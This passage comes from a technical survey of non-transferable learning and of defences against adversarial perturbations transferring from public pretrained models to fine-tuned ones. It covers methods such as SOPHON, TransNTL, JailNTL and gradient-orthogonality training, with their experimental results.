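Making auxiliary labels harder to predict from $z$ lowers $I(z;y|n)$ and so raises the left side. But the left side is only an upper bound on $I(z;n)$, so raising it does not force $I(z;n)$ to increase, and the MMD term is needed to increase $I(z;n)$ itself.

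In the experiments, NTL reduced accuracy on the authorised domain only slightly. With MNIST-M (handwritten digits on varied backgrounds) as the authorised domain and plain MNIST digits as the forbidden one, ordinary training gave 91.3% accuracy on MNIST-M and 97.0% on MNIST. NTL gave 89.2% on MNIST-M and 11.7% on MNIST, where guessing among the ten digits would give 10%. Across all pairs of five datasets of digits, accuracy on the forbidden domain fell by about 80% in relative terms and accuracy on the authorised one by 1% to 2%.

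### When the forbidden domain is unknown

The target-specified version of NTL uses real data from the forbidden domain as the auxiliary domain. A provider who cannot list every forbidden use needs the source-only version, which generates substitute data. Wang, Xu and colleagues train a generative adversarial network on the authorised data, so that its generator learns to produce images a second network cannot tell from real ones. They then push the generated images to five set distances from the authorised data while requiring them to keep their class. They freeze different parts of the generator to vary the direction in which the images move away from the data. All the generated images together serve as the auxiliary domain in the NTL objective.

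Non-transferable learning blocks transfer less consistently when the training data only approximate the forbidden domain. For a model trained on synthetic digits, accuracy on MNIST fell from 60.4% to 39.2%, compared with 10.7% for the target-specified version. For most other pairs of domains, accuracy fell to between 6% and 21%.

Either version can also use a patch, a faint pattern added to the pixels. The patch works like a password if patched images are the authorised domain and everything else is forbidden. If patched images are instead the forbidden domain, the model's failure on them identifies its owner. In the ownership tests, six watermark-removal methods, including fine-tuning on 30% of the training data, failed to restore accuracy on patched images.

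### Training against simulated fine-tuning

A user who has labelled data from the forbidden domain can simply fine-tune on it. *SOPHON* includes this possibility in the objective. Let $\phi$ be a fine-tuning procedure, $f_\theta$ the released model, $\mathcal{D}_A$ the forbidden domain and $\mathcal{D}_S$ the original one. The provider solves

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A, \phi \sim \Phi}\, \mathcal{L}(\phi(f_\theta(x))) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_S}\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x))$$

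where $\Phi$ now stands for a collection of fine-tuning procedures and $\mu$ balances the two aims. The first term rewards a high loss after fine-tuning. No formula gives that loss directly, because fine-tuning is itself a long optimisation, so the method simulates it inside the training loop:

1. Copy the current model and draw a random fine-tuning setup, with its own learning rate and batch size.
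2. Fine-tune the copy for 50 steps on forbidden data, and test it after each step on other data from the same domain.
3. Add up the test losses and update the original weights to make the fine-tuned copies worse.
4. Train the original weights on the authorised domain to repair any damage there.

The method repeats these steps for 800 rounds by default. An exact update in step 3 would need second derivatives because each copy depends on the original weights through a chain of updates. The method instead uses a first-order approximation, which needs less computation.

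The method also needs a different loss. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's score for a class is the predicted probability minus the correct one. This gradient grows as predictions get worse, so training to worsen them takes larger and larger steps and tends to diverge. NTL's cap deals with this by switching the term off. *SOPHON* instead minimises $-\log(1-\hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct label. This loss flattens out as $\hat{y}$ approaches zero. An alternative loss pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every class. It needs no labels, but it suppresses every classification task on the forbidden images, whereas the first loss can target one task, such as guessing race from faces, and leave others intact.

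In the main experiment, the provider trained an image classifier on ten easy ImageNet classes and tried to prevent its use on CIFAR10. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning all weights, the unprotected model reached 84.8% on CIFAR10 and a model protected by plain NTL reached 84.4%. The *SOPHON* model reached 15.2%, below the 62.7% of a model trained from scratch. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. In a similar test on a small image generator, fine-tuning the protected model on faces was also less effective than training from scratch. *Patronus* (2025), however, argues that methods of this kind focus on simple classification and do not extend easily to text-to-image systems, which have several components and far broader pretraining.

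### Restricting fine-tuning on any task

*SOPHON* needs data from the forbidden domain. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement and try to make a language model hard to fine-tune for any task. Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training, uses a short warm-up to find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. The provider then trains only those weights and leaves the others at their random starting values. It releases all the weights but keeps secret which ones it trained (the mask).

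A fine-tuner without the mask changes both kinds of weight. The paper argues that this disrupts what the model has learned, because the loss is fairly flat along the trained directions and steep along the untrained ones. The proof is incomplete because it relies on the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. For small steps the first-order term is larger, and the paper concedes that this term has no guaranteed sign.

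In the experiments, the protection weakened fine-tuning but did not come close to blocking it. Full fine-tuning raised an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model's average across nine scores from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from about 38% to 69%. With the private mask, the average rose from 42% to 60%. On one task, judging whether a film review is positive, the protected model improved from 50.8% to 76.0%, while the ordinary model reached 83.1%.

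The claim that masking preserves the base model's abilities has little support here. Both models had been trained on only about 164 million tokens (word fragments) and scored near chance on several tasks before fine-tuning, so they had little ability to lose. The secrecy of the mask also needs a harder test. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot use gradients to tell trained weights from untrained ones, but they assume the outsider knows neither the share of masked weights nor how masking affects gradients.

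Providers who do know what they want to suppress can also act during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from a language model's training data and interleaved normal training with steps that raised the model's loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. A determined fine-tuner can still train on that many tokens.

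### How well the barriers hold

The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* lists eleven NTL methods and presents NTLBench, a benchmark that tests five of them under common conditions. Nearly all fit the pattern of a loss to lower on the authorised domain and a loss to raise on the forbidden one. Some raise the second loss directly, as the original method does, while others train the model towards chosen wrong answers, which converges more reliably. Besides the original NTL and SOPHON, the benchmark covers three methods:

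- CUTI-domain redraws forbidden images in the authorised style and trains the model to fail on those too.
- CUPI-domain is a related method that also adds random styles.
- H-NTL trains the model to respond to an image's content in the authorised domain and to its style in the forbidden one.

All five methods worked well on simple datasets before any attack. They did less well on Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four styles. An ordinary model scored 66.4% on the authorised domain and 36.9% on the forbidden one. The original NTL barely changed either score (64.8% and 32.4%). CUPI-domain cut them to 11.6% and 2.3%, which met the goal of poor performance on the forbidden domain but left the model useless on the authorised one.

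NTLBench then ran 15 attacks on models trained with CIFAR10 and STL10, which have matching classes. Each attacker had 10% of the relevant training data. The table gives accuracy on the forbidden domain after the most successful attack in each group. An ordinary model scores 65.7% on that domain.

| Method | Before attack | Fine-tuning on authorised data | Fine-tuning on labelled forbidden data | Adaptation to unlabelled forbidden data |
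|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

For every method, at least one attack removed most of the barrier. SOPHON's result is the most surprising because it resisted least, even though it is the only one of the five designed to resist fine-tuning on forbidden data. In the SOPHON paper the order was reversed, with plain NTL recovering to over 84% and SOPHON staying near 15%.

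The setups differed in architecture, data and length of fine-tuning, and the two domains in NTLBench share their classes, so what a model learns on one carries over more easily to the other. SOPHON also started from a weak position in NTLBench, with 24.8% on the forbidden domain and only 69.5% on the authorised one, which suggests that its training had not converged. The architecture alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since *SOPHON* reported at most 18% after fine-tuning for a network of the same family. Because its ranking depends this much on the setup, SOPHON gives a provider little assurance about fine-tuners whose setups are unknown.

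The results in the column for authorised data come from TransNTL, an attack that Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) presented in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*. They noticed that NTL models make similar mistakes on the forbidden domain and on authorised images with a little random noise added. In both cases the model is overconfident and puts nearly everything in a single class. An attacker without any forbidden data can therefore use noisy or blurred authorised images instead. TransNTL fine-tunes the model to give the same answers on these altered images as on the clean ones, which also repairs its accuracy on the forbidden domain.

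With 10% of the authorised data, TransNTL raised accuracy on forbidden domains by up to 55.0 points when these were natural image sets. The largest gain, 71.7 points (from 17.6% to 89.3%), came in an ownership test where the forbidden images were patched copies of authorised ones. An ordinary model scored 94.0% on that test. Plain fine-tuning on the same data barely raised accuracy on forbidden domains, which explains why the earlier removal tests had been reassuring.

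Hong and colleagues also propose a defence, which adds the attack's consistency term to NTL training. It stopped TransNTL completely on one pair of datasets, but on another, accuracy on the forbidden domain still rose from 7.0% to 23.6%. Both tests used the attack that the defence had trained against, so they give little evidence of how it would perform against a modified attack.

An attacker can bypass the barrier even without access to the weights. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong et al., 2025) describes JailNTL, which alters the images rather than the model. It trains a network to redraw forbidden images in the authorised style while preserving their content, then submits the results to the model. With 1% of the authorised data and some unlabelled forbidden images, it raised accuracy on STL10 from 9.8% to 61.4% against the original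 NTL, and from 9.0% to 64.7% against CUTI-domain. Gains were smaller where the styles differed more. On VisDA, which pairs two sets of images of 12 kinds of object, accuracy rose by about 15 points.

The full attack uses the model's output scores to improve the disguise, but it hardly needs them. A version that learned only from the images reached 59.6% and 64.0% on the same STL10 tests. The protected models could evidently still recognise the objects, and non-transferable learning had only changed how they responded to the forbidden style.

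### Accuracy and adversarial weakness

The NTL objective lowers accuracy outside the source domain, but none of its terms includes an adversarial perturbation. $L_S$ and $L_A$ measure losses on clean inputs, and the MMD compares the features of the two domains. The objective therefore doesn't constrain the angle between the input gradients of the public and fine-tuned models, which adversarial transfer depends on. To control that angle, the provider would need a training objective that targets the adversarial weaknesses the two models share.

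NTL may make a model less robust on the authorised domain. Hong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to MNIST digits, which were the authorised domain. An ordinary model classified 95.6% of the noisy digits correctly, compared with 66.1% for the NTL model and 9.1% for the CUTI-domain model. They attribute this to the loss, which rises steeply on the authorised domain when the weights change slightly but stays fairly flat on the forbidden one. A model's sensitivity to random noise does not show whether models fine-tuned from it are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions, but a provider who used NTL to protect fine-tuned models would have to rule out this side effect.

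The strong forms of the method also conflict with the purpose of releasing a pretrained model. Private Mask Pre-Training treats everyone without the mask as unauthorised, including the fine-tuners whom a defence against adversarial transfer should protect. If the provider gave them the mask, they would update only the masked weights, and the other 30% would remain identical to those in the attacker's copy.

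Narrower restrictions avoid part of this conflict. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that a protected 2-billion-parameter language model could still learn economics through ordinary fine-tuning. After an attacker then trained it on the forbidden material for ten epochs, it scored 5.06% on the paper's measure of regained capability, compared with 6.50% for an unprotected model put through the same steps.

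## Training models so that perturbations do not carry over

A defender can try to keep adversarial perturbations from transferring between two models by adding a training penalty that grows when the models share weaknesses. The penalty is based on either the angle between the models' input gradients or the correlation between their internal features. Researchers tried both between 2018 and 2021, mostly on pairs of small image classifiers that they trained themselves. The provider of a pretrained model has a harder problem, because the fine-tuned models it wants to protect do not exist yet when pretraining ends.

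### The objective and one training step

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two models' input gradients at the same input, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ their classification losses. The basic objective is

$$L_1 + L_2 + \lambda \cos^2(g_1, g_2), \qquad \cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\| \, \|g_2\|}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. At a cosine of zero, a small perturbation crafted on one model should have almost no effect on the other. Without the square, training could keep lowering the total by driving the cosine to $-1$. The square has its minimum at zero, where the gradients are orthogonal.

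Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, set out the procedure in full. One training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, compute each model's classification loss and update its weights as usual.
2. For every image, compute the derivative of each model's probability for the correct label with respect to the pixels.
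3. Compute the cosine between the two derivatives and square it.
4. Differentiate the squared cosine with respect to both models' weights, and update them again.

Step 4 takes the most computation because the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so its derivative with respect to the weights is a second derivative. Step 2 uses probabilities rather than raw scores because a perturbation could leave the correct label's raw score unchanged and still raise another label's score above it.

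The other penalty compares features. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, take the features $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ that two models compute at the same layer for a batch of images, and fit the best linear prediction of $Z_2$ from $Z_1$. Let $SS_{total}$ be the variation of $Z_2$ around its mean and $SS_{res}$ the part that the prediction fails to explain. The penalty is

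$$\mathcal{L}_R = \log(SS_{total} + c) - \log(SS_{res} + c)$$

with a small constant $c$ for stability. If the first model's features explain 99% of the variation in the second's, the penalty is about 4.6. At 60% it is about 0.9, and it reaches zero when they explain nothing.

This version avoids second derivatives, but the linear fit is meaningless unless the batch contains more images than there are features. Wiedeman and Wang used batches of 500 images for 64 features and 1,250 for 448, so an encoder with thousands of features would need very large batches. The penalty also detects only linear relations. If one model's feature were the square of the other's, the two could be uncorrelated even though a perturbation that changed one still changed the other.

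### Experiments with pairs of models

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) reported the first evidence, from a defence that inserted noise-removing networks at up to three points in LeNet, a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers crafted perturbations against the version with all three networks switched on and tested them on versions with one or two. Their strongest attack transferred at most 0.3% of the time when the cosine between the two versions' gradients was 0.19 to 0.25, but 78% to 96% of the time when it was 0.65 to 0.77.

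To test whether the angle was the cause, they then trained 16 pairs of LeNet models on MNIST digits, eight with parallel gradients and eight with perpendicular ones. They measured "relevant" transfer, which counts only errors that a comparison of the two models' answers would miss. The median rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

The 2019 paper repeated the test with 20 pairs of models per setting and added pairs with no penalty and pairs with opposed gradients. It also forced the two models in each pair to have gradients of similar length, since a difference in length alone can distort the transfer rate. When one model's gradients were about 70 times as long as the other's, perturbations transferred to that model 77% of the time and to the other 14% of the time. A low transfer rate can therefore result from short gradients in the target model as well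 as from a difference in gradient direction.

| Gradients trained to be | Transfer, first to second model | Transfer, second to first model |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| Parallel | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| Perpendicular | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Opposed | 43.5% | 48.7% |

The perpendicular pairs had an average cosine of 0.002 on test images, compared with 0.21 for unconstrained pairs, so the penalty generalised to new images. It reduced accuracy by only about 0.2 points on this easy task.

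The attack in both papers transferred less than a third of the time between unconstrained models, which is odd given its loose bound. The bound was 1.0, which lets the attacker turn any pixel fully black or white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a 2017 study of the same digits, a single gradient step with a much tighter bound transferred between two convolutional networks 68% of the time, so a better attack might have raised every rate in the table.

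Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, came closer to the case of a public and a private model. They froze a finished reference model and trained a new one of the same architecture to be accurate while keeping its gradients orthogonal to the reference's. (The penalty as printed is the plain cosine, which would reward opposed gradients. The cosines they report all end slightly above zero, so the code may differ from the formula.)

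On CIFAR10, the cosine between two separately trained VGG-11 networks was 0.38. The penalty reduced it to 0.007, but accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.2%. PGD perturbations crafted on the reference model and bounded at 3% of the pixel range fooled the model trained with the penalty on 8.6% of the images it had classified correctly. At a bound of 5%, they fooled it on 22.0%, which was 67.8 points lower than the rate for an ordinary retrained model.

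The same training protected ResNet-20, a network with shortcut connections between layers, much less. Its cosine fell even lower, to 0.002, but PGD still fooled it on 47.7% of images at the smaller bound and 69.3% at the larger. A near-zero cosine therefore does not guarantee a low transfer rate.

On ImageNet photographs, training a VGG-16 network took about 70 hours with the penalty and just over three hours without it. The orthogonal VGG-16 made fewer errors than an ordinary one on perturbations from three other architectures that were not used in the penalty. This suggests that the training changed the model's weaknesses more broadly than the objective required.

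Wiedeman and Wang first tested a simpler idea, pushing the two models' weights apart. Transfer rates did not depend on the distance between the weights, and the models' features remained almost perfectly linearly related. This means that fine-tuning does not protect a model merely by moving its weights far from their pretrained values.

The correlation penalty reduced transfer between MNIST classifiers. In one illustration, the share of variation common to the two models' main features fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. Accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. The benefit shrank as the perturbations grew, and many of the larger ones still transferred.

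### Orthogonality at a point and over a distance

In the 2019 experiment, perturbations transferred more often between models with opposed gradients than between unconstrained ones. Opposed gradients should have given the best protection, because to first order a step that lowers one model's confidence in the correct label raises the other's. Adam and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The gradients were not perfectly opposed, and a large perturbation may move the input past the point where the second model's confidence peaks, so that its confidence falls again.

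The second reason, which also applies to orthogonal gradients, is that the penalty fixes the angle at the clean input, while the attacker moves away from that input. If the target's gradient can change by up to $\beta$ per unit of distance, it can change by up to $\beta\epsilon$ over a step of length $\epsilon$. Once that change is as large as the gradient, the angle at the start of the step no longer constrains the angle at the end. PGD exploits this automatically because it computes a new gradient after every step.

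*TRS* (2021) makes the point precisely. It proves that the probability that a targeted perturbation fools both of two models is at most

$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + c_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the models' average losses on clean data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean input, $B$ is the greatest length of the gradients and $c_{\max}$ is the highest cosine between them at any input. When the gradients are parallel, the factor in the large brackets is 2. When they are orthogonal everywhere, it is still 1.71. Orthogonality therefore shrinks that term by only about 15%, and shorter or smoother gradients can tighten the bound much more. In practice $c_{\max}$ is also well above zero, because training controls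 the average cosine on the training images and not the highest cosine anywhere.

The experiments in *TRS* agree with the theory. They use white-box attacks on whole ensembles, which are groups of models that classify by combining their outputs. An ensemble trained only for a low cosine had 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR10 under one-step FGSM with a bound of 0.02, but 0% under 50 steps of PGD with half that bound.

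The full method adds a second penalty on the largest gradient near each training image, which has to be found by an inner search. An ensemble trained this way kept 50.5% accuracy under the same PGD attack. This smoothness penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty, and it works by making each model harder to attack from any direction, so much of the gain is ordinary robustness.

### Later work

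After 2021 this line of research continued mainly in ensembles, where it had begun with *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019). That method penalises cosine similarity among all the members' gradients, so that an input that fools one member is less likely to fool the rest. *LOTOS* (2024) applies orthogonality layer by layer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes newer methods that add adversarial training against publicly available models, or enforce diversity among internal representations and use faster attacks. *Learning from Peers* (2025) also combines ensembles with adversarial training.

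*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still lists orthogonal gradients among the defences against transfer, but calls adversarial training the de facto standard. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why. It tested each defence against perturbations from 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, and reported accuracy under the worst combination. On CIFAR-10, adding a diversity penalty to adversarial training did not help. The best ordinary adversarially trained model of the same architecture kept 68.8% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for adversarial training with *TRS* and 59.6% with DVERGE, which trains ensemble members to rely on different non-robust features. On the harder CIFAR-100, adding *TRS* raised accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 39.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.9 points.

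In all these ensembles the defender trains every member and can keep them all private, whereas the provider of a pretrained model has to publish it and never sees the models fine-tuned from it.

### Shared and separate weaknesses

Training a model so that perturbations do not carry over can work only if two models can both be accurate without being vulnerable to the same perturbations. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found evidence both for and against this possibility.

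They first asked how many mutually perpendicular directions would fool a model. If the attacker needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the steepest possible rise in loss, the number is, to first order, $1/\alpha^2$ rounded down. An attacker who needs only a third of the white-box effect, as in the linear example earlier, has nine such directions.

For a fully connected network on MNIST, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled it, and 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, where about 15 directions fooled the first and 2 of those fooled the second. Random mixtures still fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

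The models' decision boundaries also lay close together. An adversarial step had to travel 1.64 on average to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 further or nearer. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was trained with an early form of adversarial training. The attack's budget of 5 was still easily enough to cross both boundaries. To stop the attack, a defence would have had to move the second boundary several times as far as adversarial training did.

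Tramèr and colleagues give a counterexample. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model cannot use the pattern, but the quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two values.

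After retraining on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Flipping the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model, the usual gradient step fooled the linear one, and neither perturbation worked on the other model. Two models can therefore solve the same task from the same inputs and be vulnerable to different perturbations.

The example needed an artificial second clue and two different kinds of model. A public model and its fine-tuned copy, by contrast, have the same architecture and starting weights, and they share features.

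### A two-level objective for the provider

A provider cannot penalise the cosine with a private model that nobody has trained yet, but it can simulate one. Let $\theta$ be the public weights, $\tau$ a task drawn from a varied collection, and $\theta_\tau$ the weights after fine-tuning on that task. The provider would solve

$$\min_\theta \; L_{pre}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_\tau \left[ L_\tau(\theta_\tau, x + \delta_\theta, y) \right]$$

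$$\theta_\tau = \text{FineTune}(\theta, \tau), \qquad \delta_\theta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} A(\theta, x, \delta)$$

where $L_{pre}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss and $A$ is the attacker's substitute loss on the public model, such as the distance between its representations of $x + \delta$ and $x$. The problem has two levels because the outer minimisation depends on the results of two inner ones, the fine-tuning and the attack. One step would run as follows:

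1. Copy the public model, draw a task and an adaptation method (full fine-tuning, LoRA or a new head) and fine-tune the copy for a few dozen steps.
2. Take new inputs from the same task and craft perturbations on the public model, without using the copy.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the perturbed inputs.
4. Update the public weights to lower that loss.
5. Take ordinary pretraining steps to repair any lost accuracy.

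The simulated fine-tuning comes from *SOPHON*, which uses it to make the copies fail, but here the aim is to make them withstand an attack. In step 2, the provider could use the perturbations from *Downstream Transfer Attack*, which suggests using them for adversarial training. Against the attacks in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, the penalty would be the probability the copy assigns to the attacker's chosen label.

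This objective combines published parts, but it is untested, and no published implementation of it seems to exist. The closest method is in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, which aims for a single adversarially tuned encoder that stays robust on many tasks without retraining for each. However, that method is for people who fine-tune models.

Three difficulties are apparent without an experiment. The first is that approximating step 4 to save computation may reduce the method to something close to adversarial training. Let the copy's weights be $\theta + \Delta\theta$. A first-order approximation like *SOPHON*'s would treat both $\Delta\theta$ and the perturbation as constants, so the update would adjust $\theta$ to make a model at $\theta + \Delta\theta$ classify the perturbed inputs correctly. If $\Delta\theta$ is small, this is almost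 the same as adversarially training the public model on its own perturbations. The result might still be useful to the provider, since an adversarially trained public model gave the best protection in the transfer experiments, but the simulated fine-tuning would have contributed little.

The training also requires a lot of computation. With 50 fine-tuning steps, as in *SOPHON*, and a ten-step attack, each update of the public weights must be preceded by about 60 gradient computations. Jalwana and colleagues' training was already far slower than normal, even though it used a fixed reference model and did not simulate fine-tuning.

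Finally, the attacker can fine-tune too. Arakelyan and colleagues used one fine-tuned model to attack another from the same encoder, so a provider would have to prevent transfer between fine-tuned models as well as between the public model and each of them. Even if the provider makes every descendant's gradient orthogonal to the public model's, the descendants may still resemble one another, in which case an attacker who trains one can use it as a surrogate for the rest.

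Such an attacker can also cover both possibilities at once. The average of two perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a perturbation in that direction needs to be only 1.41 times as long to do the same first-order harm to both models. The 2019 paper gives a factor of two, but it compares step sizes without correcting for the shorter length of the averaged gradient. An attacker whose bound is three times what a white-box attack needs can use either length. In the 2018 experiments, an attack's success rate rose from 14.0% to 98.4% when it worked through the different versions of the defended LeNet while crafting its perturbations.

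The provider could add perturbations from simulated siblings to the training objective. The more siblings it simulates, the closer the objective comes to requiring robustness against any perturbation within the bound.

### Frozen encoders

The objective cannot work for every fine-tuner who freezes the encoder and trains only a head. A perturbation then shifts the representation by

$$\Delta = f_{\theta_0}(x + \delta) - f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

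The private models all use the public weights $\theta_0$, so $\Delta$ is the same in each, and the attacker can compute it exactly. The models differ only in how their heads respond to $\Delta$.

If a perturbation shifts the encoder's output by any nonzero $\Delta$, some head will misclassify the perturbed input. For example, a linear head with two labels might score an input as $w \cdot f_{\theta_0}(x) + b$ and give the correct label when the score is positive. If $w = -\Delta$ and $b$ is set so that the clean input scores $\frac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, the perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta = -\|\Delta\|^2$, to $-\frac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, and the label flips. To protect every possible head, the provider would need an encoder whose output stays the same under all allowed perturbations. Since a chain of small changes can turn any image into any other, such an encoder would give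 every image the same representation.

The provider does not know which heads people will build, so it cannot reliably steer the shifts into directions that those heads do not use, even though real heads are not arbitrary. Suppose that a perturbation changes an encoder's texture features but not its shape features. A road-sign classifier that uses only shape would be safe, but a fabric classifier that relies on texture would not.

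Limiting the argument to accurate heads makes the attacker's job easier. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perturbation will fool a linear head on a fixed feature map, for some inputs, if the head's weights point sufficiently along the line between the two classes' average features and the perturbation moves the features mainly along that line. In their experiments, accurate models met the condition on the weights. An attacker with a few labelled examples can estimate the averages, much as Cong and colleagues did with their class prototypes for brain recordings.

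The provider's only remaining option is to make $\Delta$ small compared with the distances between classes. This would protect both frozen and fine-tuned models, but it amounts to making the public encoder itself adversarially robust. Strict non-transfer, where the public model remains vulnerable but models derived from it are not, requires fine-tuning to change the encoder.

Partial freezing should fall in between, and one experiment by Wiedeman and Wang supports this. They built a network that compresses and reconstructs images along two routes, with a correlation penalty between them. The routes had six layers each and shared four of them, then two, then none. The fewer layers they shared, the more likely at least one route was to produce a recognisable image under attack. Wiedeman and Wang conclude that perturbations that take effect in shared layers reach both routes. LoRA and similar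 methods keep most of the public computation, so fine-tuners who use them would gain the least from a provider's efforts.

### Features that carry both weakness and accuracy

Even with full fine-tuning, separating two models' weaknesses may mean giving up features that help with the task. Orthogonal training barely reduced accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by 3.4 to 5.5 points on CIFAR10, depending on the architecture. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further as the penalty increased, from 58.1% to 57.1% at a cosine of 0.35, 55.0% at 0.012 and 53.2% at 0.002. The losses may be larger on photographs because they offer fewer alternative features than digits, which can be told apart in many ways.

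In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues perturbed images of 3s and 7s without using a model, by moving each image towards the average of the other class. The correct digit was still obvious to a person. Accuracy fell from at least 98% in every case to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network. Every linear or quadratic model that did not rely on the difference between the class averages had low accuracy even on unperturbed images, so no training penalty could have removed the shared weakness from those two kinds of model and kept their accuracy. The convolutional network depended less on that difference, so training may be able to remove more of the weakness from richer models without losing accuracy.

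Jalwana and colleagues offer some evidence that ordinary and orthogonal models rely on the same objects but are sensitive to different pixel patterns within them. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the answers looked similar for both kinds of model, with a dog's face or a shark's eye standing out in each. The maps are coarse and cover only a handful of pictures, so they provide little evidence about fine texture, where non-robust features often lie.

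A provider has less freedom than the researchers had in these experiments, because people fine-tune a public encoder for its useful features, and a good descendant keeps many of them. A strong penalty on correlation between the public model and its simulated descendants would push fine-tuning to discard those features. A milder penalty could work where the new task offers other, equally predictive features, like the extra pixels that Tramèr and colleagues added to their digit images. Nobody knows how often natural images offer such alternatives.

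## What the fine-tuner can do

Fine-tuners can make the private model differ enough from the public one that perturbations crafted on the public weights no longer work on it, or they can train the private model to resist perturbations from any source. The first approach usually takes less compute, but it works best against attackers who don't know how the fine-tuner changed the model.

### How much of the public model to keep

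The simplest way for a fine-tuner to move away from the pretrained model is to freeze fewer layers. Wang, Yao and colleagues built four private image classifiers on public models, freezing the number of layers that gave the highest accuracy for each task. They then attacked these classifiers with the method described earlier, which imitates a target image's internal representation in the public model.

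| Task | Layers frozen | Accuracy | Targeted attack success | Non-targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The tasks and perturbation budgets differ between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of freezing. Still, the traffic-sign attack had the largest budget and did worse than the attacks on faces and irises, as one would expect if unfreezing helps.

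An unfrozen layer's weights may still change little during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of a public model to tell ants from bees, following a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch. The targeted attack succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when they trained only the last layer. They attributed the small difference to the short training and low learning rate.

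Many fine-tuners also have too little data to unfreeze many layers. With 90 photographs per person, unfreezing the whole face recogniser cut its accuracy from 98.55% to 75.85%. With 50, accuracy fell from 97.69% when training only the last layer to 19.1% when training two more. Even with enough data, full fine-tuning gave little protection against later, stronger feature attacks.

### Dropped pixels and neuron distances

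Wang and colleagues tested two defences for fine-tuners who need to keep most of the public model. One leaves the model unchanged and deletes a random share of the input's pixels before classifying what remains. It does this three times and takes the majority answer. Because the attacker has tuned the perturbation closely to the image, losing some pixels may stop the perturbation from working.

On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels lowered accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4% and the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but non-targeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. The defence was unusable for the iris classifier, because deleting 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%. An attacker who expects the defence can delete pixels at random while crafting the perturbation, so that it still works after the defence is applied.

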